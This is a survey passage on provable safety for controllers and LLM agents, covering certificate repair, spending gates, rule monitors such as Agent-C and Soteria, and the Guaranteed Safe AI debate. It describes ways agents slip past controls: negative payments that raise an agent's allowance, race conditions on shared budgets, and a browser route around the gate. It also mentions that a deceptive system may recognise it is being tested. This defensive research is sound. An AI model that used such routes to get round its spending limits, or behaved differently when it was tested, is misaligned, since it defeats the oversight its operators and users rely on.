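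A certified set still doesn't guarantee safety forever. A run that stays in the set for N steps can begin another N under the same guarantee, as in the return argument, but each round of N steps adds risk, just as each step does when the risk per step is fixed.

The experiment used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car has two state variables, and the method used 108 features. For each of two learning algorithms, adding a shield increased the number of training runs with no unsafe steps from 9 of 30 to all 30. The share of runs that reached the goal rose from 77% to 93% with one algorithm and fell from 77% to 67% with the other.

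These results don't test the theorem, because its main assumption is false for this car. If the assumption held, the probability of landing in a given region would change gradually with the state, because the features do. But the car has no random disturbance, so this probability jumps from 0 to 1. The experiment still shows that the shield can be useful as a heuristic. Thirty runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 10% on its failure rate per run.

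### A new obstacle after deployment

A certificate can also become invalid when the surroundings change. If somebody leaves a pallet in a warehouse, the unsafe set grows, and a robot's old invariant may contain states in which the robot hits the pallet. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the certificate only near the new obstacle.

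Their method draws a box around the obstacle. By default, the box extends past the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width, so an obstacle between 2 and 3 gets a box from 0 to 5. Outside the box, the old policy and the old certificate B remain in use. Inside, the method needs a local certificate C that is positive on the obstacle and at most zero wherever a run can enter the box. If C is at most zero at one step, it must still be at most zero at the next step inside the box.

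A run from a start state then has B ≤ 0 until it enters the box and C ≤ 0 while it is inside. The run might still leave the box in a state where B is positive, so the method encloses all possible exit states and checks B on them. If B ≤ 0 at every exit state, the combined certificate proves that the system avoids both old and new obstacles forever. Lv and colleagues impose somewhat stricter conditions at the border than safety alone requires.

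To find C, the method first keeps the policy fixed and changes only the last layer of an existing certificate network. The conditions on C at the grid points are then linear in that layer's weights, so a linear program can find the weights. Lipschitz margins extend the result to the states between grid points. If there is no solution, the method also adjusts the policy inside the box, and if that fails, it retrains both the policy and the certificate there.

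They tested four small simulated systems, each with five obstacles that appeared one after another, and every repair succeeded. These are the times for the first three obstacles:

| System | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 25 min | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 22 min | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s |
| Mountain car | 19 min | 5.4 min | 29 s | 29 s |
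| Pendulum | failed within 2 h | 15.5 min | 83 s | 86 s |

From the second obstacle on, full retraining failed on every system. Lv and colleagues report that repair was 17.3 times faster on average, but this covers only three cases, with ratios of about 22, 26 and 3.5. After five obstacles, the average reward had fallen by 16.2%.

The first repair took longest on the mountain car and the pendulum because it needed local retraining. Later repairs could adapt the resulting local certificate, but adapting the original certificate always failed on these two systems. With a box margin 40% smaller than the default, the policy had too little room to steer around the obstacle, and with one 40% larger, the method had to retrain.

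Lv and colleagues also compared repair with a shield that checks every action. Over 200 runs of B1 with three obstacles, repair took a total of 96 seconds and the shield took 573. The shield succeeded in only 97% of runs. If the other 3% were collisions, the shield can't have had a controlled invariant set for the new surroundings, so the experiment did not compare repair with the proven shields of the earlier sections.

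The new guarantee begins only when the repair is finished, so the machine needs a safe way to wait until then, possibly for several minutes. If an obstacle appears directly in front of a moving machine, a collision may already be unavoidable, in which case no certificate exists. The proof also assumes exact dynamics, no disturbances, and an exactly known obstacle position. With several obstacles, the system must be unable to jump from one obstacle's box into another's in a single step, although the method can treat neighbouring obstacles as one large obstacle.

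When the errors have known bounds, Lv and colleagues suggest enlarging the unsafe set or tightening the margins. Enlarging the unsafe set works for an obstacle whose position is uncertain by, say, 5 centimetres. It does not work in general for errors in the dynamics, which can add up over a run until they exceed any fixed enlargement. The condition on each step needs a margin for these errors.

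## Language-model agents and rules on their actions

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model acts by calling software tools, for example to look up an order, send an email or make a payment. Proving that such an agent stays safe forever requires defining a state, a set of possible next states and a safe set, as it does for a drone or a car.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the first two. The state contains the text the model will read next, its latest output, any tool call waiting to run, the last tool's output, and the *tool state*, meaning the values stored in the databases, files and accounts that the tools use. In each cycle of a run, the model writes text, software extracts a tool call from it, the tool runs, and the result goes into the model's next input. Only running the tool changes the tool state.

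Nobody can calculate everything a large model might write in response to every input. The practical solution is to over-approximate by assuming the model may write anything, so the proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained. Defining the safe set is harder, because software can't check a condition like "the customer comes to no harm". The proofs below all use conditions that software can check, such as "every refund goes to the account that paid".

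### A spending limit

Suppose an agent may spend at most L dollars. A ledger records how much it has spent and how much it has committed to payments that are still open. Every payment has to go through a gate, which works as follows:

- The agent requests a payment of up to m dollars, where m must not be negative. The gate approves it only if spent + committed + m ≤ L, and then adds m to the committed amount.
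- When the payment settles at an actual price of a ≤ m, the ledger removes m from the committed amount and adds a to the spent amount.
- If the payment fails, the ledger removes m from the committed amount.

With a limit of $100, a run might include these steps:

| Event | Spent | Committed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State so far | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Agent requests $35, gate refuses | 40 | 30 | 70 |
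| Agent requests $25, gate approves | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| The $30 payment settles at $22 | 62 | 25 | 87 |
| The $25 payment fails | 62 | 0 | 62 |

Let X be the set of states in which the total, spent + committed, is at most L and the committed amount is the sum of the open payments, none of which is negative. An approval never raises the total above L. A settlement changes the total by a − m, which is at most zero, and a failed payment lowers it. Nothing else the model writes affects the ledger, so no step leads out of X. The start state, in which both amounts are zero, is in X, so X is an invariant. Since the committed amount is never negative, the spent amount never exceeds L, whatever the model writes.

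"Spent is at most L" is not an invariant by itself. A gate that checked only the spent amount would have approved the $35 request, and the agent would have spent $105 if both open payments had then settled in full. The committed amount serves the same purpose as the extra bounds in Lamport's buffer proof.

The gate also needs no lookahead, unlike the drone's shield, because refusing a payment always keeps the system in X.

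Small errors can break the proof. *Concordat* (2026), which describes a framework for agents, reports that an early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by handing part of its budget to another. The gate must also check and commit in a single step. If two sub-agents both read that $30 is left before either commits, each may spend all of it. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this kind of race with agents that pay for calls to a language model. The version that mishandled the shared budget overspent in all 30 runs, while three versions that handled it properly never did.

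Khan also proves a spending bound like the one above and lists its assumptions. The most important is a ≤ m, meaning that no call costs more than the amount reserved for it. This fails for models whose hidden reasoning is billed, because the limit on the length of the answer doesn't cover the reasoning. Khan's default method is cautious and reserves on average about six times what a call turns out to cost, so it may refuse calls that the budget could have covered. If nobody knows whether a payment went through, the ledger should count the full reservation as spent, which is how *Agent libOS* (2026) treats uncertain outcomes when it meters computing resources.

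### A payment that bypasses the gate

Suppose the agent can also use a web browser that stores the user's card details. From a state with $95 spent and nothing committed, a $10 purchase in the browser takes the real spending to $105, so a single step leads out of X. If the model of the system includes the browser and nothing else limits the card, the greatest fixed point is empty, because the agent can keep buying from any state.

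If the model leaves out the browser, the proof is still valid, but it applies to a different system. The ledger would still show $95, so it would give no warning. The designer has to remove the second route, send it through the gate, or put the limit somewhere that all routes share, such as the bank account. Khan similarly recommends a cap on the provider's servers when an agent uses only one provider, because code on the user's side can't bypass it.

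### Rules about sequences of calls

Many rules for agents are simpler than a ledger. *AgentSpec* (2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm any transaction above a certain amount. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences that ship with agents check individual calls or prompts in this way. A rule that caps each payment at $50, for example, doesn't limit the total an agent can spend.

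Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, checks each tool call against the whole record of earlier calls. One of its rules for an online shop is that the agent must identify a user before it opens that user's order. When the model proposes a call, a solver checks whether the record, including that call, could still be completed while satisfying every rule. If not, the model must propose something else.

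The set of records that can still be completed is an invariant. Kamath and colleagues prove that every allowed call keeps the record in this set. They then show by induction that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules, however long it is. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists Agent-C among methods that offer only one-step or short-horizon guarantees, which seems too harsh for rules about what must happen first. The guarantee is weaker for rules about what must happen later, such as closing a file after opening it, because a run can end in an error with the file still open. The proof also assumes that no other process changes the tool state.

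On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, by about four percentage points for each model. The second result is more informative because it shows that enforcement did not make the agents less useful, which was also true of the first shields for learning agents.

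### Checking the plan as well

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a proof before the agent acts. The model writes a plan as a small program with branches, and a program verifier checks that every path through it obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. For example, the verifier rejects a plan that cancels a flight booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown. Plans may not contain loops, so the proof covers only a finite horizon. It also assumes that the tools behave as their descriptions specify.

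The agent may still depart from its plan, and some plans fail to pass within the permitted number of attempts. A monitor therefore checks each call against the record, much as Agent-C does. These are the numbers of rule violations on 50 airline tasks as He and colleagues added one component after another:

| Components | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
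| Verification added | 10 | 24 |
| Reusable sub-plans added | 12 | 22 |
| Monitor added | 0 | 0 |

Almost all of the safety comes from the monitor. The plan mainly helps the agent find another way to finish the task when the monitor blocks a call. With Claude Opus 4.6, the full system completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative, but it cost more than twice as much.

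Across 207 tasks and four models, the full system had no violations, while no other method followed the rules in more than 93% of tasks on any benchmark. But the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation, and He and colleagues corrected and added some rules while auditing the results. The result is therefore good evidence that the monitor works, but much weaker evidence that the rules capture what the airline wanted.

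### When refusing is not safe

A gate works for payments because refusing one is harmless. An agent that steers a car towards an obstacle can't stay safe by refusing to act. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train a filter that replaces dangerous actions, as a shield does. They define the largest safe set as the states from which some policy avoids failure forever, which is νC for the agent's internal picture of the world. They describe this set with a function V, the smallest margin to failure that the best policy would ever reach. V satisfies a fixed-point equation:

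V(now) = the maximum, over actions, of min(margin after the action, expected V afterwards)

The safe set is where V ≥ 0. Because the equation uses an expected value, even an exact solution would not guarantee safety in the worst case. Pandya and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning on a small language model, so they have test results but no proof of safety.

In simulated driving from text descriptions, 77.3% of runs with the filter reached the goal safely and 18.8% failed. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, prompted to do the same job, succeeded in 39.5%. But the filter detected only 56% of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail. Its learned safe set was therefore too large, as happens when the recursion that computes a safe set stops too early.

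They also tested a shopping agent that could remove at most five items to bring its cart under $50 by checkout. The filter succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, while the untrained version of the same model succeeded from five. A gate at the checkout would have enforced the budget all eight times, but it would not have selected which items to remove.

### How far can such proofs reach?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for proofs about how advanced AI systems affect the world, not only about ledgers and records. It proposes three components: a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. The verifier may also prove a bound on the probability of harm.

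They mainly argue that tests cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system, because testers may miss a failure, a deceptive system may recognise that it is being tested, and conditions change after release. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

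Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proof did not cover the landing. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality.

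*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that an over-approximation is enough, and that a monitor can switch to a backup controller if observations contradict the model. Other approaches to safety also make assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets people inspect those assumptions. But in a complicated setting, an over-approximation may allow so many outcomes that no useful policy can be proved safe, as with coarse grids for the bouncing ball.

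Specifying harm may be harder still. A commenter on Dickson's post accepts that people can prove a program does what they want, but says that proving it never triggers an unknown fault in somebody else's server is different, because the specification would have to cover every way the rest of the world can go wrong. The proponents would instead specify permitted states for one application at a time. They consider power grids and supply chains suitable, but concede that chatbots are not, because natural language is too open. This limitation matters for general-purpose agents, which act on natural-language instructions and can affect almost anything a computer can reach.

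Hatfield-Dodds also points out that even small language models are far too large for today's verifiers. This is a serious problem for any proof about what a model will choose to do, but not for the spending gate, whose proof holds whatever the model chooses. A related objection from computability theory is that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* answers that people can still verify particular programs. Steve Omohundro, another proponent, similarly argues under Dickson's post that engineers should design systems so that their safety is provable.

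Dickson expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods. The proponents reply that proofs about short periods can be enough if a simpler backup controller is available. Before each step, the verifier only has to show that the step will leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover. This gives safety forever, provided that the backup has a controlled invariant set, which somebody still has to find for the given setting.

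The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and it now does. Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs, but argued that modelling and specification are the harder problems. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form that a verifier can analyse. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone would not make such a model safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.
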